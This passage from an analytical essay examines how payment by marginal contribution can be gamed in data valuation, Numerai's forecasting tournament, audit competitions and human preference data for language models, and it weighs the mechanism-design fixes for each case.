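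Other semivalues help only in some cases. The Banzhaf value gives little weight to small sets in a large dataset, and its rankings barely moved when Diehl and Wilson changed how they treated such sets. The other two choices affected Banzhaf and Shapley rankings about equally. The protection also depends on having many players. In the game with Ana, Dan and Ben, setting the value of single submissions to 0 raises Ben's raw Banzhaf pay from 40 points to 60.

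When there are many submissions, leave-one-out credit never uses small sets of them. Changing the scale can alter the amounts credited but not how submissions rank. A payer can still influence the credit by choosing the test questions or setting the penalties for different mistakes.

A payer who scored rationales through a reward model would similarly have to value a model trained on two or three people's rationales, choose a scale for the model's errors and decide how many false alarms offset one missed leak. The principle should apply here too, but the published figures come from simple models, so the effect on pay for rationales could be much larger or smaller.

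### Limiting the payer's choices

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) independently finds the same sensitivity and offers a way to check for it. The method places each data point in a low-dimensional space, where every value function corresponds to a linear measurement. A payer can then see how much the value function would have to change before the ranking of the data points changed. An honest payer could use this check to avoid basing differences in pay on an arbitrary choice of value function.

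A dishonest payer needs outside constraints. Diehl and Wilson suggest recording how the payer chose its value function, agreeing on the function with the people affected, or setting standards for particular fields. The payer could also publish the function before work begins, but contributors could then tailor their submissions to it. As a compromise, the payer could publish a hash of the scoring rule and test questions in advance and reveal both after payment, as in the commit-reveal procedure that Opentensor proposed. Contributors could then check that the payer hadn't switched the rule. However, the payer would need new questions for the next round and could still have chosen a biased rule at the start.

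Even an independent auditor with a fixed rule may not prevent gaming if the payer controls the model. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, studied a company that owes authors money according to their influence on its model's output. A third party calculates the payments from genuine copies of the books and the model the company actually runs. The company doesn't know which attribution method the third party uses.

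The company can still cut its bill by reversing the Outlier Attack. If it trains the model further on the authors' books, the model handles them better, which shrinks their gradients and therefore their credit. The company can also make the model partly forget books that are free to use, which increases those books' gradients and shifts credit to them.

Keating and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as written by authors who had to be paid. Further training alone cut the authors' pay by 9.1 per cent under TRAK and 6.9 per cent under LoGra, both gradient-based methods. Adding strong forgetting raised the cuts to 62.5 and 16.7 per cent. In a separate example with *Star Wars*-like text, the author's share of each dollar fell from 45 cents to 10.

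The method that produced these savings also made the model worse at predicting the next piece of unseen text from the authors' books, with accuracy falling from 68.1 to 48.4 per cent. A milder version cut TRAK pay by 35.8 per cent and left accuracy at 58.0 per cent. Keating and colleagues argue that the company gets more value from the authors while paying them less, because a language-model judge matched the output to the right book 82.1 per cent of the time, up from 67.4. These results support the claim for recognisable style, but a company that needs accurate predictions would have less reason to try the method.

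A developer could reduce pay for rationales in the same way by training its reward model on them for longer before calculating credit, though no experiment has tested this. It might do so unintentionally, since further training is a normal way to improve a model. A contract could specify the stage of training at which the auditor calculates credit. The auditor could also measure marginal contributions by retraining the model with and without a contributor's work, using a fixed procedure. Pay would then no longer depend on the size of the gradients in the finished model.

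## Numerai: paying forecasters for what they add to a combined forecast

Since 2020, Numerai, a hedge fund that managed about $700 million in 2026, has paid outsiders for improving a shared forecast. Participants train models on its data and submit predictions for many stocks. They can stake Numeraire (NMR), its crypto token, on each submission. Numerai adds tokens to the stake if the predictions score well and destroys some or all of the stake if they score badly.

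Numerai averages the staked predictions, weighted by stake, into a forecast called the Meta Model, which guides the fund's trades. According to Numerai's *Staking*, stakes help separate serious predictions from noise, because even random submissions sometimes score well by luck. Numerai also scores unstaked submissions but gives them no weight in the Meta Model.

### Three accounts whose losses cancelled

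In late 2019 and most of 2020, Numerai also paid a bonus to stakers near the top of its leaderboard, with no matching penalty for a low rank. *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020), a participant's blog post, explains that a model only had to stay in the top 300 most of the time for its stake to grow exponentially.

Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes how one user exploited the leaderboard bonus. In October 2019, three accounts each staked exactly 40 NMR on the same day. One used a simple combination of a few features, which made its results swing widely, and it reached the top of the leaderboard. Numerai found a second account that looked like its opposite, but their scores didn't quite cancel. It then found the third account, and the three scores added up to zero in every round.

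While the stakes were equal, the accounts' gains and losses cancelled out and the user kept the bonus. In less than six months, the original 120 tokens became 222, with 167 in the leading account and 38 and 17 in the other two.

Numerai announced that it would cancel all the payouts, return the 120 tokens and ban the accounts, but then changed its mind. The user kept the tokens and could continue to take part, but couldn't earn the bonus during its remaining 100 days. One reason for the reversal was that the user had never evened out the stakes. With 167 tokens in one account and 17 in another, gains and losses didn't cancel even when the scores added up to zero, so the user had taken a real risk on the leading model. Numerai also decided that participants shouldn't have to guess which strategies it would punish, and that it was responsible for designing a rule nobody could exploit. It went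 ahead with its plan to end the bonus, and Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* scheduled the end for 9 September 2020.

### Why one-sided rewards invite opposite submissions

Suppose Ana knows nothing about shares. She ranks them at random, submits the ranking from one account and its exact reverse from another, and stakes 100 tokens on each. If the first submission scores 0.05, the second scores −0.05. If the payout is stake times score, she gains 5 tokens on one account and loses 5 on the other. If the payer rewards positive scores but doesn't charge for negative ones, she earns 5 tokens whichever ranking does better. Her two submissions cancel in the combined forecast, so the payer gets nothing for those tokens.

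In general, if a rule pays g(s) for a score of s, the pair earns g(s) + g(−s). Ana profits without any knowledge whenever that sum is positive. A bonus for high rank can make the sum positive even if the ordinary payouts are symmetrical.

Human feedback could have the same problem. If a developer pays a bonus for every comparison that later proves correct and charges nothing for mistakes, a contributor with two accounts can collect the bonus every time by preferring answer A with one account and answer B with the other.

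### From leave-one-out to True Contribution

Numerai replaced the bonus with Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. The trial version used leave-one-out credit with random sampling. Numerai drew about two thirds of the stakers, gave the participant being scored an average stake, and compared the sample's combined forecast with and without that participant's predictions. It averaged the results over 20 draws. During the trial, Numerai developed a second version, which scores only the part of a forecast that the Meta Model doesn't already contain.

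A later measure, True Contribution, was meant to capture the effect on the fund's returns. An optimiser turns the Meta Model into a portfolio and limits how heavily the portfolio depends on any one feature. Numerai was concerned that a participant could predict well and earn large payouts while hardly affecting what the fund bought. It first tried rebuilding the portfolio without each participant in turn, but small stakers then got almost no credit and unstaked models got none. It therefore measured how quickly the portfolio's return R changes as participant i's stake sᵢ increases:

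$$\mathrm{TC}_i=\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}.$$

A single optimisation gives this figure for every participant, including those with no stake. Numerai averaged the figure over 100 runs, leaving out a random half of the stakes each time. This is similar to how the Banzhaf value is calculated.

When Numerai announced the change back to MMC, it described several practical problems with True Contribution. Participants couldn't reproduce their scores because the optimiser was private. Its settings changed occasionally and differed between the company's two funds, and the size of the funds also affected the results. Payment on True Contribution was also optional, so many large stakers chose to be paid only for their correlation with the target, and earned tokens while their contribution was persistently negative. Stakes returned 30.65 per cent on average over a year in which the fund performed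 poorly.

From 2 January 2024, Numerai paid 0.5 times a forecast's correlation with the target plus 2 times its MMC.

### How Meta Model Contribution works

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation. Numerai ranks the participant's predictions and the Meta Model's, then rescales both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let p and m be the rescaled forecasts, y the target, centred on zero, and n the number of stocks. Numerai removes the part of p that m explains and measures the covariance between the remainder and the target:

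$$\mathrm{MMC}=\frac1n\,y^{\top}(p-\rho m)=\mathrm{cov}(p,y)-\rho\,\mathrm{cov}(m,y),$$

where ρ is the correlation between p and m. The formula answers a question from Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, about how much the Meta Model's correlation with the target would change if a model's stake rose slightly. Mixing a small amount ε of p into m changes that correlation by about ε × MMC, divided by the standard deviation of y.

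Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the target is 0.03.

| Forecast | Covariance with target | Correlation with Meta Model | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Ben's | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.007 |
| Cal's exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| The reverse of Ana's | −0.02 | −0.5 | −0.005 |

Ana and Ben predict equally well, but Ben's forecast is so close to the Meta Model, and so much less accurate than it, that giving his forecast more weight would make the Meta Model worse. Cal's copy scores exactly zero, as Numerai's *MMC(2)* said it would. Ana can't profit from the reverse of her forecast either, as long as Numerai charges for negative scores at the same rate as it pays for positive ones.

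### Copied forecasts and divided stakes

If Cal copies Ana's predictions instead of the Meta Model, he gets the same score as she does. A participant in the forum thread *What's the value of similar or low performance models?* asked what would happen if 100 people copied a good public model, since the fund would pay 100 times for something it already had. A score based on correlation alone does not prevent this. Under MMC, each copy's stake gives the forecast more weight in the Meta Model, which lowers the score of everyone who submits that forecast.

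For example, suppose Ana's forecast and the combined forecast of everyone else are unrelated, and each has a covariance of 0.02 with the target. When Ana's forecast has a tenth of the total stake, its MMC is 0.0176. If copies raise its share to a fifth, its MMC falls to 0.0141, and at half it reaches zero. Above half, Ana and her copiers lose tokens.

A forecaster gains nothing by dividing a stake between accounts that submit the same forecast. If the forecast's score is s, one account with a stake of K earns Ks, and two accounts that split K into K₁ and K₂ earn (K₁ + K₂)s, which equals Ks. The Meta Model doesn't change, since it depends on the total stake on a forecast, not the number of accounts. Limits on gains and losses make no difference either if they are percentages of the stake. In a discussion below Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?*, one participant suggests spreading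 three models over nine accounts, but only because this makes it easier to move stake between models.

### What participants objected to

Some participants thought MMC was unfair to the people who had made the Meta Model good. One pointed out in *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* that if the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, everybody's MMC would be zero. The same problem can arise when the Meta Model is far from perfect. In the example with two unrelated forecasts, equal stakes are the best possible mix, so adding a little more of either forecast wouldn't help, and both have an MMC of zero. Yet if the target has a standard deviation of 1, removing either forecast would cut the Meta Model's correlation from 0.028 to 0.020. Each forecast would get 0.008 under leave-one-out credit and 0.014 under the Shapley value.

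Numerai replied that a model with a positive correlation and an MMC of zero offers nothing that Numerai and other participants don't already know. It added that most stakes are too small for their presence in the Meta Model to matter, and that participants couldn't calculate a leave-one-out version of MMC themselves. Another participant suggested that past payouts had already bought the existing Meta Model. The critic answered that Numerai has to rebuild it every round and still needs people to submit. That is a good argument for keeping some pay for correlation, as Numerai did after first announcing that it would pay only for MMC.

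Participants in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* raised other problems. They worried that people would constantly retrain their models to chase whatever the Meta Model had missed, making it swing back and forth for no good reason. They also warned that a high compulsory multiplier could force everyone to bet too much, which can ruin even a forecaster with a good model. By one participant's count, the 20 largest stakes controlled 50.6 per cent of the Meta Model, and 12 of those 20 belonged to below-average performers. Staking is supposed to shift influence towards better forecasters, but this can take years if the weaker ones start out rich.

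Forecasters also risk a fall in the price of Numerai's token, NMR. *Why I quit Numerai* (2023) is one forecaster's account of cashing out more than $20,000 in lifetime winnings and leaving. The model was still earning tokens, but the forecaster left because NMR's price had fallen faster than the stake had grown.

### The current payout rule

Numerai has changed the payout weights three times in 2026. For rounds from 6 November, the return on a stake is

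$$8\times\mathrm{NCORR}+32\times\mathrm{NMMC},$$

limited to a gain of 200 per cent and a loss of 100 per cent. Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR as a forecast's correlation with the target after Numerai removes its exposure to certain known factors, and NMMC as its contribution to the Meta Model after the same adjustment. Scoring covers 60 trading days, so the stake stays locked for about 12 weeks.

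A forecast with an NCORR of 0.03 and an NMMC of 0.01 has a return of 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56, so a stake of 10 tokens earns 5.6. Under the full rule, a copy of the Meta Model with the same NCORR has an NMMC of zero but still earns 2.4 tokens on the same stake. To submit such a copy, participants would have to approximate the Meta Model before the round closes.

The unequal limits also let a forecaster profit from opposite submissions, but only when returns exceed 100 per cent, which would take scores nearly twice as high as those in the last example. If Ana stakes 10 tokens on each of two opposite forecasts and their returns before the limits are 1.5 and −1.5, she gains 15 tokens and loses only 10. Under the earlier limits of 100 per cent in both directions, she would have had no net gain. Numerai also scheduled a penalty from 14 November that reduces gains, but not losses, for forecasts that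 change a lot between submissions. This would make the trick less profitable for anyone who submits new random predictions each time.

### What staking would mean for paid reviewers

No human-feedback project is known to make reviewers stake money on their rationales, so the case for it rests on analogy. A stake would make careless work costly and, if losses counted as much as gains, would remove the profit from submitting opposite judgements. Paying in proportion to stake would also remove the reward for dividing work among accounts.

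However, pay proportional to stake suits forecasts better than rationales. When a forecaster stakes more, Numerai gives their forecast more weight in the combined forecast. A rationale that exposes a privacy leak is equally useful whether its author stakes $5 or $500. If Ana and Dan explained the same flaw and Dan staked ten times as much, he would earn ten times as much for the same work.

The developer could instead require a fixed deposit for each submission and pay by Shapley value. But if it returned the deposit for any sound rationale, Ana could still profit by submitting hers twice. The deposit would only tie up her money for a while, so the developer would still need to discount duplicates, as audit competitions do.

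Honest reviewers could also lose money by chance, because noise in training affects their measured contributions. A Numerai participant can spread a stake over 64 overlapping rounds, which gives good and bad luck more opportunity to even out than it has for a reviewer who submits a few rationales. The developer shouldn't keep the forfeited deposits, because it would choose the value function that determines who loses them. Numerai avoids this conflict of interest by destroying the tokens that participants lose.

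Many reviewers couldn't afford a deposit. At the $15 median hourly wage that American data workers reported in the survey described earlier, a $300 deposit equals 20 hours' pay, and on Numerai's timetable they would be without it for about 12 weeks. Numerai is happy for participants who doubt their own models to leave, and it hoped that its move to MMC would reduce the number of stakers. A developer who wants to know how different people judge an assistant would lose more if people left, because a deposit would exclude poor reviewers as well as careless ones. Letting poor reviewers submit without a stake wouldn't help if their work then had no influence, as at Numerai.

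A fairer arrangement would guarantee a wage and put only bonuses at risk. The developer could hold back part of each bonus for a few months and deduct later losses from it, so nobody would need savings to start. But a new account would have no bonuses to lose, so someone could open two accounts, submit opposite judgements and abandon whichever did worse, unless the developer knew that both belonged to the same person.

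## Audit competitions: paying reviewers who find the same flaw

Audit competitions pay people to find flaws in software that runs on a blockchain and often controls large sums of money. They resemble paid oversight more closely than Numerai's tournament does, because participants submit written explanations of the flaws they find, and several people often explain the same one.

In an audit competition, the owner of the code offers a prize, and anyone can report flaws, usually for one to three weeks. A judge then rejects invalid reports, rates the severity of the rest and groups those that describe the same flaw. Code4rena, the platform that invented the format, says its contests attract more than 100 researchers on average. Its judges treat two reports as duplicates if a reasonable fix for one underlying cause would stop both problems. This also limits splitting, because someone who reports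 two consequences of one bug under two names has submitted duplicates. A developer would find this test harder to apply to rationales, since a language model rarely has a single faulty line to fix.

### The scoring rule

If n accounts report the same flaw, each one earns

$$s\,\frac{d^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

points, where s depends on the severity of the flaw and d is a discount factor below 1. Dividing by n shares the points equally, and the discount makes the total smaller with each extra report. If s is 10 and d is 0.9, a sole finder earns 10 points, two finders earn 4.5 each and three earn 2.7 each.

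Code4rena's *Awarding* sets d at 0.85 and gives 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* and Cyfrin's guide to its CodeHawks contests, *How Payouts Work*, both set d at 0.9 and give 5 points for a high-severity flaw and 1 for a medium one. Code4rena and Sherlock both say they designed the rule to deter people from using several accounts.

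Cantina, another platform, publishes a formula that doesn't match its own examples. The formula gives each of n finders the full points divided by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), so two finders of a 10-point flaw would get 5.6 points each, and a sole finder could collect 11.1 points by reporting it twice. But the examples on the same page and Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* both give 4.5 points each for two finders and 2.7 for three. Those figures fit the usual rule with d = 0.9, so the stated formula is probably a mistake.

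The rule pays much more for flaws that few reviewers find. In Code4rena's sample results, the sole finder of a high-severity flaw earns 4,799 USDC, a crypto token worth about a dollar. Nineteen people who report another high-severity flaw share 201 USDC, partly because the judge gives 15 of them only partial credit.

### When a second account pays

Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, showed that the discount is too small to deter reviewers from reporting the same flaw from several accounts. Suppose Ana and Dan both find a high-severity flaw worth 10 points, and d is 0.9. If each reports it once, each earns 4.5 points. If Ana reports it again from a second account, each of the three reports earns 2.7 points, so she earns 5.4 in total. If nobody else has found the flaw, a second report cuts her total from 10 points to 9.

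The same comparison works for any number of reports. If h honest people report the flaw and Ana reports it once, she earns a fraction dʰ/(h + 1) of the full points. If she submits k reports, there are h + k in all, and she collects k shares of dʰ⁺ᵏ⁻¹/(h + k). Dividing the second amount by the first gives her manipulation gain:

$$G=\frac{k(h+1)}{h+k}\,d^{\,k-1}.$$

The fraction is the Shapley gain from the earlier copying games with h + 1 contributors, and the contest multiplies it by d for each extra report.

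| Honest reports | d = 0.9, Ana reports twice | d = 0.9, three times | d = 0.85, twice | d = 0.85, three times | d = 0.5, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.64 | 2.03 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 0.91 |

Drastic Watermelon found that with d = 0.9, filing two to six reports earns more than filing one if at least one other person has found the flaw. With d = 0.85, only two or three reports are sure to earn more. The lower factor also reduces Ana's largest possible gain on a 10-point flaw from 1.24 points to 0.72.

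Reporting twice is profitable whenever

$$d>\frac{h+2}{2(h+1)}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.75 with one honest rival and 0.67 with two, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of rivals grows. Doubling is therefore unprofitable in every case only if the contest sets d to 1/2 or less. Agarwal and colleagues reached the same threshold for their similarity penalty, which has the same form as the contest rule if duplicates have a similarity of 1 and all other reports 0.

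Such a steep discount would sharply reduce pay for honest reviewers who find the same flaw. Two finders of a 10-point flaw would earn 2.5 points each instead of 4.5, and ten finders would share a total of about 0.02 points, compared with 2.3 points at d = 0.85.

Code4rena also pays a 30 per cent bonus for the best report of each flaw, and its judge selects that report for publication. The bonus is a percentage of the report's share, which shrinks with every duplicate. If all the reports are equally likely to win, the bonus therefore cuts Ana's expected gain from doubling against one rival from 13 to 8 per cent.

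### What honest finders lose

Dan's pay falls from 4.5 points to 2.7 when Ana submits a second report of the flaw they both found. He loses 1.8 points, but Ana gains only 0.9. The other 0.9 comes off the total, so each remaining point is worth slightly more money. In Drastic Watermelon's example, one of four finders reports twice and each of the other three loses 28 per cent.

Code4rena wants the scoring rule to encourage teams. It does when a team is the only one to find a flaw, because a team of two earns 10 points, while its members would earn 8.5 between them if they reported the flaw separately. But if one outsider has also found the flaw, the two would earn 4.8 points between them by reporting separately and only 4.25 as a team.

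### Sharing a fixed prize

Points are shares of a prize, so the money for one flaw depends on what else people report. In Cyfrin's example, three auditors divide $30,000. Auditor A has 6.62 of the 16.76 points and receives $11,850. If Auditor C had found one more high-severity flaw that nobody else noticed, A's pay would have fallen to about $9,130 for the same work.

In the example, all three auditors reported the same high-severity flaw. If A had reported it again under a false name, A's pay would have risen to about $13,010, while B's would have fallen from $12,660 to about $12,160 and C's from $5,490 to about $4,830. If A had instead duplicated a high-severity flaw that only A had found, A would have lost about $560.

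A fixed prize also weakens the discount. If the flaw Ana and Dan found is the only one in the contest, the discount cancels out, and Ana can raise her share from a half to two thirds by filing a second report, as she could under the plain Shapley value.

Even d = 1/2 may not protect Dan. Suppose Ana alone also finds a second 10-point flaw. If she and Dan report the shared flaw once each, she has 12.5 of the 15 points in the contest, or 83 per cent of the prize. If she reports the shared flaw twice, her points fall to 11.7 but the total falls to 12.5, so her share of the prize rises to 93 per cent. The theorem about anonymous data sellers implies that no choice of d can rule this out while the contest pays a fixed prize.

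A developer buying rationales could avoid this by paying a fixed amount per point and keeping whatever the discount saves. Contributors would then know that other people's unrelated findings couldn't reduce their pay. But the developer would save money every time it called two rationales duplicates, so someone independent should make that decision.

### Telling people about duplicates too early

As in the earlier copying games, Ana profits only if somebody else has found the flaw. Suppose she thinks that at most one other person has found it. With d = 0.9, she gains 0.9 points from a second report if someone else has found the flaw and loses 1 point if nobody has, so she needs to be at least 53 per cent sure that someone has. With d = 0.85, she needs to be 73 per cent sure.

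Some contests make guessing unnecessary by judging reports while the contest is still open. Drastic Watermelon describes how a cheat could report each flaw once, wait for the judge to mark some of them as duplicates, and then send more copies of only those. For example, someone who learns that a high-severity flaw has three reports, including their own, can add two more and raise their pay from 2.7 points to 3.94. The plan still works if new honest reports arrive, because a second report becomes relatively more profitable as the number of rivals grows.

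Early judging also helps honest participants by giving them feedback and shortening the wait for results. A contest can keep some of these benefits if it stops paying for a flaw once it reveals that someone has found it. In one Ethereum Foundation contest, developers publish fixes as soon as they receive valid reports, and duplicates count only if they arrived before the fix became public. Code4rena checks the code with an AI tool called V12, usually publishes the results within two days, and pays nothing for the flaws V12 found. These are probably the flaws that many people would have reported, and therefore the most attractive to duplicate.

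Code4rena's judges review other reports during the contest, but participants can't see one another's work until the deadline. A developer who collects rationales could likewise wait until a round closes to tell annotators how many people made each point. The developer could also list known flaws at the start and pay only for new ones, but would then learn less about how many people consider a known flaw serious.

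### Identity checks

Drastic Watermelon concludes that competitions are robust mainly because running several convincing accounts is difficult. The accounts need different internet addresses, browsers and writing styles, and they can't keep reporting the same flaws within seconds of each other. A language model can help vary the writing, but the platform keeps every report and can look for patterns later. The analysis is a calculation, not a record of actual cheating, so it doesn't show how often people get away with it.

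Code4rena allows one account per person and can cancel the awards of anyone who breaks this rule. It counts several reports of the same flaw from one account as one report, and judges reject reports that look like direct copies. Everyone must provide tax information before receiving money. For contests that began on or after 23 March 2026, people whose lifetime earnings pass $1,000 must also verify their identity before receiving more. Someone could try to keep several accounts below that limit, but each would still need its own tax details.

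Code4rena limits how many reports an account can submit per contest, based on the fraction of its past reports that were valid. An account with no record, or with a fraction below 0.2, can submit one report, or two if its owner's identity and tax details have been verified. A fraction of at least 0.4 raises the limit to ten, or removes it for a verified account. Ana would therefore have to spend time building a record for her second account before she could use it to duplicate many findings.

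Code4rena also forbids collusion, but its identity checks can't detect two real people who share a finding and report it separately.

### Floods of worthless reports

Paid reporting also attracts people who submit many weak reports, hoping one will succeed. Language models have made this much easier. The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, whose developers used to pay for reports of security flaws.

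According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg tried several ways to keep out nonsense reports written by AI. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the reports. The project ended its payments in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* says that people have since been able to report flaws on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without a reward.

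Banning AI would also have excluded useful work. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to fixes. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes AI-assisted bug finding as moving from experimental to effective in late 2025. A payer therefore has to judge whether a report is correct, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

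Checking false reports takes time, and a discount for duplicates doesn't help because each false report can describe a different imaginary flaw. In its contests, Code4rena may suspend accounts that send a lot of spam, and it usually requires code that demonstrates each serious flaw. For its separate bug bounties, it charges a deposit of 25 USDC per report and refunds it if the report is valid. With a reward of 1,000 USDC, a report is worth submitting if it has more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of success. The deposit should therefore deter people who send hundreds of hopeless reports, but not people whose reports have a small but real chance.

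Rationales would be harder to check than bug reports because most can't include a program that proves them right. A developer could still limit how many rationales a new contributor submits and raise the limit as reviewers accept more of that person's rationales.

Sherlock now offers Audit Engine, which uses AI to judge findings, filter out poor ones and merge duplicates. Sherlock's documents describe its old contests as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine, but its homepage, *Complete Lifecycle Security for Onchain Systems*, was still advertising contests in August 2026. Code4rena has announced plans to shut down, and AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that Immunefi, a rival security company, is taking on Code4rena's clients and researchers.

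## Human preference data: measuring contributions, and labellers who want to steer the model

A judge can check a bug report against the code, but to measure what one group's preferences added to a language model, a developer has to train the model without them. With n sources of preference data, computing exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, one for every non-empty set of sources.

### One training run per source

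Tamine and colleagues reduce this to n runs. Their method covers direct preference optimization and similar techniques, which train a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers normally pool all the comparisons and train once. Tamine and colleagues consider training on one source at a time, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They prove that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source shifts the relative log-probability of two answers by a fixed amount, whatever the model learned before. These shifts add up, so the order of the sources doesn't matter.

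A developer can therefore train one model on each source separately and calculate how a model trained on any set S would score an answer y to a prompt x:

$$s_S(x,y)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

Here π₀ is the original model and πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone. The scores for all answers to a prompt may be off by the same constant, but the ranking of the answers is still correct. To get v(S), Tamine and colleagues had the original model write 16 short answers to each prompt, picked the answer with the highest score under S, and averaged the grades that a reward model gave these picks.

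Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the shortcut on four small language models and nine sources from UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored chatbot answers. They trained on three, six and nine sources in three orders, then measured how strongly each model favoured the better answer in 512 new pairs. Changing the order altered these margins by at most twice as much as repeating the same training with a new random seed. The calculated scores stayed within the same limit. However, they didn't compare the resulting Shapley values with values from full retraining, which would have taken 511 runs, so the error in a source's credit is unknown.

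Training on one source at a time also produces a slightly different model from ordinary pooled training. On the smallest of the four models, the two procedures ranked the answers differently in 1.3 to 3.0 per cent of pairs.

The choice of reward model affected the credit more visibly. Broadly the same sources were valuable under three reward models, but under one of them ShareGPT and UltraChat stood clearly apart from the rest. A payer who can choose the value function could use such differences to favour a supplier.

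The method suits a few large suppliers better than many individual reviewers. The privacy project described at the start recruited 599 people, so valuing each person's work would take up to 599 runs, and a handful of annotations might change the model less than a new random seed would. The method also takes all its candidate answers from the original model, so a source gets no credit for teaching the model to give an answer it would never have written before.

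### Copies that move the model twice

The formula adds the shifts even when two sources are identical, which undermines the earlier games' assumption that a copy adds nothing. The arithmetic is simple, but no one has tested how contributors could exploit it.

Suppose the original model scores a leaking answer 1.5 above a safe one. Ana's comparisons and Dan's each raise the safe answer's score by 1 relative to the leaking one's. Getting the model to pick the safe answer is worth 60 points and takes both sets of comparisons, so each set earns a Shapley value of 30. If Ana submits her comparisons again from a second account, any two of the three sets are enough, so each earns 20 and Ana collects 40. If Dan had submitted nothing, Ana would earn 0 with one account and 60 with two. In the earlier game, where Ana's reasoning needed Dan's evidence, the same duplication cut her pay to 20.

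Ana may not even need to copy anything. At the exact optimum, a source's shift depends on what its comparisons show, not how many there are. If she split a large, uniform dataset between two accounts, each half could produce the full shift. Small datasets give noisier results in practice, but a payer using this method should still merge accounts with the same owner before training.

### Do rationales improve on bare labels?

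Just and colleagues added rationales to direct preference optimization by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\bigl[\log\sigma(m)+\gamma\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,A\succ B)\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual one, where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer A over B. The second rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the rationale r, and γ sets the weight of this term. With the same number of comparisons, adding rationales raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 8 to 9 per cent. The model was also less prone to long-winded answers and false statements. But the rationales were machine-written, some by models with no more than 8 billion parameters. A developer who can get this benefit almost for free should pay people only for what their rationales add beyond it. The proof behind the one-run-per-source method doesn't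 cover the extra term, because it applies only to losses that depend solely on margins between answers.

Evidence on human rationales is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested reward models that gave reasons before choosing between two answers. They scored 90.0 or lower on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and generally did worse than models that only scored each answer. The paper suggests that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively by itself than by following human explanations. But the two kinds of model also compared answers differently, so the result may be weak evidence about the rationales.

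Two later studies from Alibaba found that human rationales help when developers use them to check a model's reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that criticise two answers and then pick one. Such a model would be right half the time by guessing, and 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The researchers gave a model extra reward when it chose correctly and its main criticisms also matched those of a human annotator. Both models they tried did better on new examples with this method than when trained on the choices alone.

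Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke each human rationale into separate points and counted how many a model also found. In one example, people preferred the second of two sets of advertisements. Three of their four points were faults in the first set, including that it left out the product's name and ran over the length limit, and the fourth was that the second set left out an idea the prompt had asked for. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set, but o3 made three of the four points and o3-mini made none. When training rewarded a correct choice only to the extent that the model's points matched the human ones, results on two tests of reward models improved by an average of 5 per cent over training on choices alone. The share of human points that the trained model found rose from 25 to 37 per cent.

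The human rationales in both studies came from the HelpSteer3 data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* limited annotators to one or two sentences, and their explanations averaged 215 characters, down from 483 in the previous collection. Short explanations can therefore be useful, and a length limit leaves less room for padding.

Neither study measured what any one person's rationales added, but both are relevant to how a developer might pay for them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also trained a second model on examples with human rationales to predict how well a critique would match a human one, then applied it to examples without them. This worked about as well as using human rationales for every example, which suggests that rationales can quickly become substitutes for one another. Once a developer has enough to train the second model, another ordinary rationale may earn very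 little under any marginal-contribution rule, while one about an unfamiliar kind of mistake could still earn a lot.

Breaking rationales into points could also help a payer recognise repeated findings. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used a language model to match the points and let each point match only once, so that one vague criticism couldn't count as several specific ones. Two matching models gave almost the same scores. Matching points this way is more promising than applying a similarity threshold to whole texts, although nobody was rewording the points to avoid a match.

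### Labellers who misreport to get the model they want

All the manipulations so far were for money. Labellers may also care how the finished model behaves, especially if it will give advice on politics, religion or their own profession. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who receive no payment and want only to influence the model. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by answering as if they had different preferences. Let Jᵢ be how much labeller i likes the resulting model, Dᵢ* the labels i would give honestly, D̃ᵢ any other labels i might give, and D₋ᵢ everyone else's labels. The method π̂ must satisfy

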